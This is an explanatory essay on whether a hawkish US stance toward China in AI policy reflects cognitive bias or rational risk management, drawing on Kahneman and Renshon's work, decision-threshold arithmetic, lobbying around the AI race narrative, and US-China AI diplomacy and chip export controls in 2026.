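# Whether a Hawkish Tilt in AI Policy Is a Bias or a Rational Response to the Stakes

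## What a hawkish tilt is and when leaning one way counts as an error

A hawkish tilt in AI policy is a consistent lean toward suspecting a rival country and choosing competition or coercion over mutual restraint. The phrase comes up mostly in arguments about the United States and China. Some researchers regard the tilt as a predictable error of judgment, while others see it as sensible insurance, because a country that wrongly trusts a rival with stronger AI might never recover. The two camps can agree on nearly every fact about China and still disagree about policy, since the lean can come from a bad estimate or from a good estimate combined with very unequal stakes.

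### A limit that a rival might secretly break

Suppose a government is considering a draft agreement with its main rival under which neither would train an AI system with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Inspectors from each country could visit the other's known data centers and count the chips, but they could not visit a data center they did not know about. The rival could therefore sign, train AI in secret, and have much stronger AI a year or two later. The government has to sign or refuse before it knows whether the rival would cheat.

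| | The rival would keep the limit | The rival would secretly break it |
|---|---|---|
| **The government signs** | Mutual restraint | Missed threat |
| **The government refuses** | False alarm | Justified refusal |

A false alarm means treating a rival as a threat when it would have kept to mutual restraint. This leads to a race that neither side needed, with the spending and hurried safety work that a race brings. A missed threat means trusting a rival that then exploits the trust. The harm depends on what the rival could gain from a hidden program. In the worst case, it gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower or dictate to all its rivals.

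The two mistakes also differ in how easy they are to notice. A government that signs an agreement with a cheat will probably find out, perhaps too late, but one that refuses to sign never sees what the rival would have done under the agreement. With no limit to keep, the rival may well build as fast as it can, which is what the suspicious officials predicted. A historical record with many missed threats and few false alarms is therefore weaker evidence for suspicion than it looks.

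Political scientists call part of this loop a security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950 for situations in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. A large data center built to defend a country's networks looks much the same from abroad as one built to attack someone else's.

The harm the loop does depends on what the rival wants. In a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, each side prefers mutual restraint but would race if the other did. Two governments with those preferences can end up racing only because each doubts the other. Other rivals would rather race whatever the other side does. Suspicion of such a rival is correct, and an agreement with it is only as reliable as the inspections that verify compliance.

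### What the word "hawkish" covers

People call an official hawkish for saying that China is about to catch up in AI, for saying that China means harm, or for wanting tough export controls. The first is a high estimate of the rival's capability, the second is a high estimate of its hostility, and the third is a hard policy response. Each can occur without the others. One official may believe that Chinese developers are close behind and conclude that a deal is urgent because nobody can win the race easily. Another may believe that they are far behind and want strict controls to keep them there. A third may think China is probably sincere but still reject a draft agreement because they believe inspectors have no way to find a hidden data center.

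Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave an example of such a mixture in an interview on November 20, 2026, reported in the Reuters story *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). He said the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own chips. He also called Chinese AI models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and argued that American developers had to keep their lead as the best defense. He thus combined a low estimate of China's chipmaking with concern about how Chinese models are being used and a firm policy. These parts need different evidence, and calling them all "hawkish" hides that.

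Capability is the easiest part to check, because analysts can count chips and test models once developers release them. Hostility is much harder to check, because a government's intentions may be secret, divided or not yet formed. Analysts can judge a policy response only by whether it suits the beliefs and aims of the people who chose it, since a response is neither true nor false.

### Tilted estimates and tilted choices

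Suppose burnt toast causes 99 of every 100 alarms from a kitchen smoke detector. Few owners would want a less sensitive detector, because checking a false alarm takes a minute, while a missed fire can kill someone.

Suppose two people live with this detector and both get up for every alarm. One knows that only 1 alarm in 100 is a fire, while the other believes that half are, but nobody could tell them apart by how they act at home. They would act differently if they were in charge of an operating room with the same detector, because clearing the room in the middle of surgery may kill the patient. The person with the accurate belief would send someone to look for smoke first, while the person with the inflated belief would clear the room.

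A tilted estimate is a belief about a rival that errs toward hostility or strength more often than the evidence warrants. Psychologists have described several biases that could produce one. A tilted choice is a decision to guard against a threat despite judging it unlikely, because missing it would do more harm than guarding against it needlessly. Getting up for a smoke alarm that was probably set off by toast is an example. Only the tilted estimate is a mistake by definition, and most of the dispute over hawkish AI policy is about which of the two is driving governments.

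The draft agreement shows how the two can get mixed up. Suppose the evidence supports a 10 percent chance that the rival will cheat, and the government considers a missed threat four times as bad as a false alarm. It should then refuse only if the chance of cheating exceeds 20 percent. This is its action threshold, the probability of hostile intent above which a hard line has the lower expected harm. At 10 percent, the government should sign. But an intelligence analyst who will be blamed for any missed threat might round the 10 percent up to 30 "to be safe". The minister then sees a figure above the threshold and refuses to sign.

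The greater harm of a missed threat has now been counted twice. The minister allowed for it by setting the threshold at 20 percent instead of 50, and the analyst allowed for it again inside the estimate, where the minister could not see it. If the government had thought a missed threat nineteen times as bad as a needless refusal, its threshold would have been 5 percent, and it would have refused on the unadjusted estimate of 10 percent. An outside observer sees the same refusal in both cases.

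A government can judge its rival accurately and still choose badly. It may exaggerate what the rival could gain by cheating, or leave out the dangers of the race itself. Its threshold for refusing agreements will then be too low, and it will reject some that it ought to sign. Anyone who defends a hard line as insurance should therefore justify their estimates of the harm from being cheated and the harm from racing, as well as their view of the rival.

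A single bad outcome does not show that an estimate was wrong, since events with a 10 percent chance do happen. The proper test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. If an agency gives many events a 10 percent chance, about one in ten should happen. The agency has been too alarmed if only one in fifty does, and too trusting if one in three does. Trusting governments can be miscalibrated too, and the concept of a hawkish tilt does not imply otherwise. Governments face few decisions about advanced AI, and no two are much alike, so the track record needed for this test builds up slowly.

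### What AI adds to the stakes

Much of the case for suspicion rests on the prospect of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that reached it well ahead of the others might gain a decisive advantage, and the consequences of having missed the threat would then be very hard to undo. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or "SI", as its name for AI in general, including systems and chips already on the market, so a government "SI" policy may not be about superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

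Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a powerful AI system. If racing makes loss of control more likely, a false alarm does far more harm than wasting money, and the country that wins the race may be among the victims.

### US policy toward China in late 2026

American policy at the end of 2026 contains both leanings, sometimes within the same week. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that President Trump has said the main thing in the AI race is beating China. The hostile moves surrounding Trump's May visit to Beijing included a White House memo, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In the memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged that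 organizations in China were running "industrial-scale" operations to steal the most advanced American AI.

Export controls on chips are the main instrument of the hard line. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China but licenses some weaker ones. In November, the best chip Chinese buyers could get with a license was Nvidia's H200, which Reuters called second-tier. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets some of the terms of this compromise. Shipments of a licensed product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. Production for China may not take manufacturing capacity away from American orders, and buyers must screen out unauthorized remote users. In May guidance, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) told exporters to keep seeking licenses for advanced chips meant for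 companies whose headquarters or parent company is in Macau or a country on its restricted list, which includes China.

Cooperation took shape in September, when American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI during that month's trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington within days, and the two governments then announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next session due by November, and a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The article found no major breakthroughs but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

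The September deal left much unsettled. The White House did not define an incident, as Stan pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), and Berkowitz found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The White House announced that both countries would call the technology "super intelligence", but *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state agency Xinhua, used "artificial intelligence". Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

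Bessent presented the dialogue on November 10 as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which comes close to describing the security dilemma. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he did not want new guardrails because they might cause the United States to lose its lead.

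Six days after Bessent's speech, on the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes the rule, which targets Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centers in third countries. Overseas data centers that serve companies in China and certain other countries must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing requirements, because Commerce sees a higher risk that chips sold there will end up elsewhere. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the department put the rule into force without the usual notice and comment and gave companies with pending sales 90 days to get licenses.

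The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on sales to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, part of the same administration had been leaning toward accommodating China.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Reuters, citing Bessent, reported that the main result on AI was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese foreign ministry's account was vaguer, saying that Xi called for coordination to keep the technology under human control but describing no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Nine days after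 the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). So far the agreement is a statement of principle, far from a limit that inspectors could check.

This mixture fits either explanation. The cooperative steps would do Washington little harm if China proved insincere, because a hotline and an exchange of testing methods offer few chances to cheat, and nothing announced in September or Shenzhen limits what either country may build. The hard measures apply to advanced chips, where misplaced trust could do great harm. A government that saw China accurately and strongly feared missing a threat would divide its policies in roughly this way, and so would a government that had overestimated China's hostility from the start.

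## The case that the tilt is a systematic error

*Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) makes the best-known argument that leaders lean toward suspicion by mistake. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist, and Jonathan Renshon, then a doctoral student in political science, were listing the biases psychologists had discovered over the previous few decades when they noticed that nearly all of them would push a leader in a conflict toward hawkish choices. They published the idea in a short magazine article in 2007, which drew some controversy, and wrote the 2009 chapter to clarify and expand the argument.

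They imagine a national leader who hears conflicting advice from a hawk and a dove. The biases make the hawk's arguments seem more convincing than they should. The leader will not always follow the hawk, and the hawk will sometimes be right, but over many decisions the leader will choose suspicion and aggression more often than an unbiased person would. They use "bias" to mean an error that is more likely in one direction than the other, and an estimate is tilted in the same sense.

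The evidence for their seven biases comes from experiments that mostly had nothing to do with war or diplomacy. Neither author applied them to AI, so unless another source makes the connection, an AI example can only illustrate how a bias might work.

### Misjudging the rival and oneself

The fundamental attribution error is the habit of explaining other people's behavior by their character while overlooking their circumstances. In a classic experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really thought. Some knew that the writer had chosen the position, and others knew that it had been assigned. The second group should have learned almost nothing about the writer's views from the essay, yet their guesses followed its position nearly as closely as the first group's did. Students who have learned about this error still make it. More thought can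 also make matters worse. Players in a computer game became more suspicious of their partners after spending several minutes imagining the other players' motives.

The error reverses when a distrusted rival does something friendly, because observers then attribute the act to circumstances. Interviews with political activists in five Middle Eastern countries showed both halves of the pattern. A hawk can therefore treat anything the rival does as support for the hawkish view. For example, an American official might read a huge new Chinese data center as proof of ambition, and China's willingness to hold AI talks as proof that chip controls had forced it to negotiate.

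People also overestimate how easily others can read their intentions, a bias known as the illusion of transparency. Leaders who know they mean no harm may see little need to reassure anyone. Kahneman and Renshon cite the Korean War, when American-led forces advanced toward the Yalu River on the Chinese border. American leaders had no plan to invade China and did not see how the advance would look to Chinese leaders, who had already warned that they would intervene. China sent almost 800,000 troops. In AI policy, American officials might assume that Chinese leaders see chip controls as defensive, while Chinese leaders see them as an attempt to hold back China's whole economy.

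Reactive devaluation means valuing a proposal less because a rival made it. Researchers showed Israeli Jews a peace plan written by Israel's own government, and participants liked it less when it was attributed to the Palestinians. American officials could likewise see a limit on computing power as fair in an American draft and as a trap in an identically worded Chinese one. Some suspicion is reasonable, since whoever wrote a draft may know of a loophole in it. Kahneman and Renshon accept this and claim only that leaders will be warier than an unbiased observer would be. The Israeli experiment shows that people value a rival's proposal less, but not how much of that reaction is excessive.

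Psychologists call the other three biases in this group positive illusions: an inflated opinion of one's abilities, an exaggerated sense of control, and unrealistic optimism. Kahneman and Renshon count them as a single bias. In one survey, 94 percent of university professors rated themselves better teachers than the average at their institution. Owners of new small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80 percent or more, when the real figure was about one in three. In a war game played for money, most players were too optimistic about how they would do. Those who launched unprovoked attacks were especially likely to be overconfident, although this effect was statistically significant only among men.

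Overconfidence can start a fight that accurate estimates would have prevented. If two governments each believe they have a 70 percent chance of winning, at least one is wrong, and both may prefer fighting to a settlement. Two governments this confident of winning an AI race would both see too little to gain from a limit. Overconfident negotiators also concede less and reach deadlock more often. The bias may vary between countries, however. In one study, Japanese participants showed much less unrealistic optimism than Canadians, so it would be unsafe to assume that American and Chinese leaders are equally overconfident.

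### The fear of losing

Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Most people refuse a coin toss that would either cost them $100 or win them $200. In a well-known classroom experiment, researchers gave half the participants a coffee mug and asked what they would sell it for. These owners wanted $7.12, while the other participants, who could choose between a mug and cash, valued the mug at $3.50. The owners had only just received their mugs, but they already saw selling as a loss.

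Arms talks suffer from the same asymmetry. If two countries each agree to scrap a tenth of their weapons, each feels its own cut more keenly than it enjoys the other's, and a fair deal looks unfair to both. An agreement to switch off equal numbers of AI chips could strike both countries as a bad bargain for the same reason. A country that trusts a cheat also ends up with what game theorists call the sucker's payoff, which brings a painful kind of regret. People are less attached to things they hold in order to trade, so a government should find it easier to give up chip controls it adopted to bargain with than controls it has come to see as part of its security.

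People facing a loss also take risks they would otherwise avoid. Most would rather take a 90 percent chance of losing $1,000 than lose $900 for certain, although the average loss is the same. But most prefer a certain gain of $850 to a 90 percent chance of gaining $1,000. Leaders who are losing a war may likewise fight on because a slim chance of escape looks better than certain defeat.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who feared that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival. Their warning doesn't name the bias, but it describes a choice of this form, with falling behind as the sure $900 loss and the dangerous race as the gamble.

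This bias can push governments toward caution as well as confrontation. It should make leaders cautious if they think their country is ahead, and President Trump says the United States is leading China and everyone else in AI. But leaders may also come to see a lead as something they own, so that any narrowing of it feels like a loss. The theory does not predict which view a leader will take, so it can be made to fit either boldness or caution after the event.

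### Pseudo-certainty and the worst case

Pseudo-certainty is the bias with the closest parallel in arguments about AI. When a decision unfolds in stages, it leads people to focus on what is certain in the later stage and overlook the chance that this stage will never come. Kahneman and Amos Tversky demonstrated it with two gambles.

The first gamble has two stages. In the first stage, players have a 75 percent chance of ending the game with nothing and a 25 percent chance of moving on to the second. Those who reach the second stage get either a sure $30 or an 80 percent chance of $45, depending on which they picked before the game began. In this version, 74 percent of people picked the "sure" $30.

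The second gamble has only one stage, and the choice is between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $45. These are the same two options. The sure $30 was only ever available to the quarter of players who reached the second stage, and an 80 percent chance of $45, multiplied by the 25 percent chance of reaching that stage, comes to 20 percent:

| | Two-stage version | Chance of winning | Average winnings | Chose it in two stages | Chose it in one stage |
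|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$30 option** | 25% × 100% | 25% | $7.50 | 74% | 42% |
| **$45 option** | 25% × 80% | 20% | $9.00 | 26% | 58% |

A cautious person may reasonably prefer the $30 option and a bolder person the other, but nobody has a good reason to switch between the two versions. The word "sure" seems to have made the difference, although the $30 was not guaranteed when people chose.

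Kahneman and Renshon apply this to Israel's decision about the Sinai Peninsula, which it captured from Egypt in 1967 and agreed to give back in the Camp David Accords of 1978. Israeli hawks fought hard against returning it. If war came, the peninsula would certainly help, because it kept Egyptian forces far from Israel's own borders. But the chance of losing a war is the product of two numbers:

P(Israel loses a war) = P(war) × P(Israel loses, if there is a war)

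Returning the Sinai would raise Israel's chance of losing a war if one came, but it might also make war less likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping the peninsula meant a 40 percent chance of war and a 10 percent chance of losing that war, while returning it meant a 10 percent chance of war and a 20 percent chance of losing. Someone who thinks only about the war itself sees the danger double from 10 to 20 percent, even though the overall chance of fighting a war and losing it falls from 4 percent to 2.

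One good outcome is weak evidence about a probability, so Kahneman and Renshon go too far when they write that decades of peace "strongly suggest that the hawks were wrong". A careful hawk could have started from a higher chance of war after withdrawal, multiplied the two numbers, and still wanted to keep the Sinai. But pseudo-certainty can explain why the hawks' argument sounded so strong. "Giving it up may make war less likely" sounds feeble beside a definite claim like "we will need it if there is a war".

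The corresponding sentence about AI starts with "if China gets there first". Transformer's 2026 investigation *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three ideas spread among officials under President Biden: that AI matching human abilities was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. Together they made a strong case for doing everything possible to hold China back. But the danger is real only if several uncertain assumptions all hold, including that China will try in earnest to get there first.

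Some more invented figures show why that condition matters. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that China makes an all-out attempt at superintelligence, and a 40 percent chance that such an attempt would succeed before the American one. China then has a 12 percent chance of getting there first. Suppose also that a hard American line would cut the attempt's chance of success to 30 percent. If the hard line also doubled the chance of an all-out attempt to 60 percent, China's overall chance of getting there first would rise to 18 percent. If it had no effect on China's decision, that overall chance would fall to 9 percent and the hawks would be right. Rendall and colleagues believe that China does not yet appear to be racing but might feel compelled to if Americans keep insisting that it is. Anyone who considers only the case in which China is already racing will miss that possibility.

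### A hostile rival that looks easy to beat

Two of the seven biases have opposite effects on how dangerous a rival seems. The fundamental attribution error makes the rival seem more hostile than it is, while positive illusions make it seem weaker relative to one's own side. A threat depends on both the intent and the ability to do harm, so Kahneman and Renshon's theory does not imply that leaders will overestimate threats overall.

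The two errors can still combine to produce a fight. A leader who believes a rival is hostile has a reason to confront it, and one who also believes it is weak expects to win. Bessent has a low opinion of Chinese chipmaking and worries about Chinese models, which is at least the combination the theory predicts. Overconfidence could also lead officials to underrate how fast Chinese firms can develop substitutes, and so to overrate the effectiveness of export controls.

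Many American hawks, however, warn that China is about to overtake the United States. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, reports that critics think this narrative exaggerates China's AI capabilities. If the critics are right, positive illusions cannot explain the exaggeration, because they would make hawks underestimate China. Kahneman and Renshon also concede that optimism has less clear effects when a tense situation could end in conflict or a settlement, since leaders may be too hopeful about negotiations as well. So a critic who calls American AI policy biased needs to say which estimate is too high. Overrating China's hostility would fit Kahneman and Renshon's theory well, but overrating its chips or models would need another explanation.

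### Whether groups correct the error

Governments make most foreign policy decisions in groups, where colleagues might catch each other's mistakes. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested this with three large online experiments, each on a tendency that researchers have linked to hawkish choices. Two of these tendencies, reactive devaluation and risk seeking in losses, are on the 2009 list. The third, the intentionality bias, is related to the attribution error and makes an act seem more deliberate the more harm it does. In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn't just one man making call?* (2022), Joshua Kertzer gave the example of someone on the street who seems careless if they brush against us but seems to have meant it if they slam into us.

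The researchers compared individuals with groups, some of which had a hierarchy while others decided as equals, and some of which were more diverse than others. Groups were just as susceptible to the three biases as individuals, and neither structure significantly reduced the biases. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones, and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Kertzer told the Harvard Gazette that people facing losses may be even more willing to take risks when they decide together.

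These results are evidence against a common objection to applying psychology to governments, that individual errors cancel out before they reach policy. If all members of a group lean the same way, discussion does little to offset their errors. Still, the online groups worked on a set task without intelligence reports, months to think, or staff whose job is to challenge the first draft. The experiments also did not test pseudo-certainty or overconfidence. The results make it harder to assume that a national security council would correct its members' biases, but they do not measure how biased any such council is.

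Teaching people about the biases has had mixed results. In Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, Renshon described a negotiation exercise at Harvard Business School in which participants who had learned about overconfidence showed less of it and did much better than those who had not. But an attempt to make people aware of the fundamental attribution error made the error more pronounced. A briefing on bias for officials who work on China could therefore reduce their overconfidence while making them more prone to the attribution error.

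### Error or adaptation

Kahneman and Renshon acknowledged that they had proved little. Most of their evidence came from people choosing between gambles or valuing mugs, and they thought it unreasonable to expect such findings to predict how leaders wage war or negotiate peace. They also could not prove that a bias had caused any particular decision. They measured bias against what a knowledgeable but uninvolved observer would think, and most international conflicts have no such observer. Historians can try to fill the role, but they know how things turned out and tend to find the losing side's decisions foolish.

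They also "found no deep reason" why so many biases should favor hawks, so the pattern might not hold for a different list of biases. Some of their own evidence could support a dovish bias. People tend to predict what they would like to happen, so a government at peace might expect peace to last. They acknowledged that more suspicion would have served Europe better in the 1930s, when many politicians excused Hitler's actions as a response to Germany's treatment after the First World War.

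The economist Robin Hanson proposed an explanation for the pattern that Kahneman and Renshon rejected. In a letter reproduced with their reply in his *Disagreement Case Study*, he argued that false beliefs can be useful. A salesperson who believes in a product sells more of it, and a lawyer who believes a guilty client is innocent argues better. Our ancestors may have evolved a hawkish bias because it showed others at once that they were determined and able to fight. On this view, nations might be better off with some bias, and until someone finds out whether they have too much or too little, nobody can say that hawks are more persuasive than they should be.

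Kahneman and Renshon replied that human minds evolved in bands of fewer than 100 people. Even if evolution had given those bands the right amount of aggression, they argued, there was no reason to think the same amount would suit a world with nuclear weapons. Hanson objected that he had never called the bias perfect for modern conditions, and his letter makes no such claim. He put the chance that hawkish bias is more adaptation than error at roughly 50 percent. Neither side had measured whether the bias helps or harms modern states.

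A bias can be adaptive and still distort an estimate. A salesperson who believes in a bad product is mistaken even if the belief earns a commission, and a country that overrates its rival's hostility is mistaken even if doing so helps it. Hanson's argument therefore counts against the claim that the bias does harm, but not against the claim that it exists. According to error management theory, a related idea, evolution favors leaning toward whichever mistake does less harm.

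Hanson split his 50 percent equally between two possibilities. The first is that hawkish bias helps the whole group, much as a reputation for toughness can help a person. The second, which he credited to the economist Bryan Caplan, is that it helps the individual at the group's expense, because colleagues take hawkish talk as a sign of loyalty. In the second case, an official could gain by exaggerating a threat even when doing so hurt the country.

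### Who gains from the race narrative

Companies can gain from exaggeration too, which gives critics of the hawkish tilt an explanation that does not rely on psychology. Rendall and colleagues compare the tech industry's lobbying over China to past cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. They think some promoters of the race narrative probably believe it, while others may be inflating the threat on purpose. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger claim from the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the race for global dominance largely a fiction, and observes that many of its promoters would benefit directly through investments and looser regulation.

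Transformer traces the argument about competing with China on AI back to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to be a world leader in the technology by 2030. The next year, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg faced the US Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over users' data, and argued that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. Defense contractors made the same argument to ask for more military spending on AI. Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a $249 million defense deal in 2022. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling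 him that America had to win "the AI War".

China also became an argument against regulating AI at home. In 2024, California legislators considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to safety-test powerful models before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI's suggestions to the Trump administration for a national AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to anything was a way to get it done.

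Politicians of both parties talk about AI as a contest with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing from May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China". At the same hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (Munis, 2026) named China as that enemy when lawmakers and tech executives met at the Hill and Valley Forum in Washington in March 2026. By May 2026, China had become an all-purpose argument against slowing down, according to *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026), which also noted a report that a group with tech backers had paid influencers to present China as a technological threat.

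The oldest episode may be the most telling. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The story is good evidence that a company used an alarming claim about China to ask for money, and it is also evidence that officials do not always believe lobbyists.

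The lobbying and the biases could reinforce each other. If the hawk's case is more persuasive than it deserves to be, a lobbyist who wants a tax break or a weaker safety law will do better by talking about China than about profits. This can happen without anyone lying, because companies can try several arguments and keep the ones that work, and the people who make those arguments may come to believe them.

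### Why a motive settles little

When an AI company profits from the race narrative, as Scale AI does through its contracts, that is a reason to check its claims about China, but it does not show that the claims are false. Showing that takes evidence about whether China is racing, and Transformer offers some. The Chinese government's main AI strategy, for example, does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy.

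Critics of the narrative also have ties that could bias them. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so its author had already argued the case it presents. The article also discloses that the publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Under its old name, the foundation funded two research organizations that the article lists among those that appear to have shaped Biden's policy of restricting China's access to chips. These ties do not refute the article, just as Wang's contracts do not refute his advertisement.

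The people who spread the narrative also have mixed motives. Schmidt chaired a national commission that warned in 2021 about China's progress in AI, and Wang campaigned for America to win. Yet both later signed the warning that officials might risk losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Someone who cared only about promoting the race would have little reason to publicize its worst danger.

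The larger problem for the lobbying explanation is that some of the richest companies in the industry want a softer policy on chips. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A trade group whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed tightening the controls. But the AI developer Anthropic has called for tighter ones, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Transformer shows that all these companies can present their preferred policy as the way to beat China. For Anthropic, that means keeping advanced chips out of Chinese hands, while Nvidia's allies in the Trump administration would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than have China develop its own.

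So lobbying explains why American companies mention China so often better than it explains why the government takes a hard line. The government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. Rendall and colleagues cite the decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. A government captured by the makers of advanced chips would have loosened the controls further, while one captured by defense contractors or Anthropic would hardly have loosened them at all.

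Exaggerating China's strength does not always help hawks, either. Hashim's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda* describes how China claimed before a round of trade talks that it did not need the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that was then the best the United States would sell it. Officials who wanted China to depend on American technology could conclude that they had to offer something better, and Nvidia was eager to sell a more powerful model. In that case, overestimating Chinese chipmaking would have led to looser controls.

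## The case that leaning toward suspicion is sound risk management

Suspicion of a rival can also make sense when nobody has exaggerated the threat. A homeowner who thinks a fire is unlikely still buys fire insurance, and many defenders of a hard line on AI reason the same way. They can grant that leaders have biases and lobbyists have motives of their own, and still conclude that a government should take precautions against a rival it considers probably harmless.

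### Deriving the action threshold

Consider again the government that must sign or refuse an agreement to limit AI training. Let p be the probability that the rival would secretly break the limit, L the harm from a missed threat and C the harm from a false alarm. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Refusing does harm only if the rival would have complied, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × C. Signing does harm only if the rival cheats, so its expected harm is p × L. Refusing is the better choice when

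(1 − p) × C < p × L

Adding p × C to both sides turns this into C < p × (C + L), which gives the action threshold:

p > C / (C + L)

If a missed threat does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 5, the threshold is 5/105, or about 4.8 percent. The units could be dollars or lives, because only the ratio between the two harms matters.

| Chance that the rival would cheat | Expected harm of refusing | Expected harm of signing | Better choice |
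|---|---|---|---|
| **2%** | 4.9 | 2.0 | Sign |
| **4.8%** | 4.8 | 4.8 | Either |
| **10%** | 4.5 | 10.0 | Refuse |
| **50%** | 2.5 | 50.0 | Refuse |

In the 10 percent row, the government believes the rival is nine times as likely to comply as to cheat, yet signing carries more than twice the expected harm of refusing.

In practice, correct decisions have costs and benefits too. A limit that both countries kept would save money and leave more time for safety work. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) applies the same mathematics to evolution and counts the loss of such benefits as part of the harm of the mistake. C should therefore include everything a government loses by turning down an honest offer. Even a justified refusal leaves the country paying for its own AI program. If the hard line cost 5 units whatever the rival intended, like an insurance premium, it would be worth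 taking whenever p × 100 was more than 5. The threshold would then be 5 percent, which is hardly different.

Whether the hard line works matters much more. If a hostile rival goes on building AI anyway, refusing to sign might prevent only a quarter of the harm the rival could do. The hard line would then prevent 25 units of harm instead of 100, and the threshold would rise to 5/30, or about 17 percent. So hawks need to show both that the danger is grave and that their precaution would help. The figures of 100 and 5 are also invented, and people dispute whether the real harms are anywhere near that far apart.

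### Why irreversibility lowers the threshold

Hawks usually justify assigning a large loss to misplaced trust by pointing to how long the harm would last. A government can drop a hard line once it learns that the rival was harmless, but a country dominated by a rival it trusted may never be able to correct its mistake.

Suppose a needless hard line does 1 unit of harm a year and domination by a rival does 4. If the government drops the hard line after five years, the total harm is 5 units. If the weaker country could also escape domination after five years, its loss would be 20 units and the threshold would be 20 percent. If domination lasted 25 years, the loss would be 100 units and the threshold 4.8 percent. If it lasted a century, the threshold would be 1.2 percent. The threshold falls only because domination lasts longer, since the harm per year is the same in all three cases.

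Starting out strict also keeps a government's options open while officials learn more about the rival. A government that withholds advanced chips from China this year can sell them next year, but it can't call back chips it has already sold.

This reasoning assumes that the government will find out when a hard line was unnecessary, but false alarms are hard to notice. If officials in the example took 25 years to notice their mistake, C would rise to 25 and the threshold would return to 20 percent. The reasoning also assumes that the hard line doesn't cause something irreversible, such as loss of control of AI.

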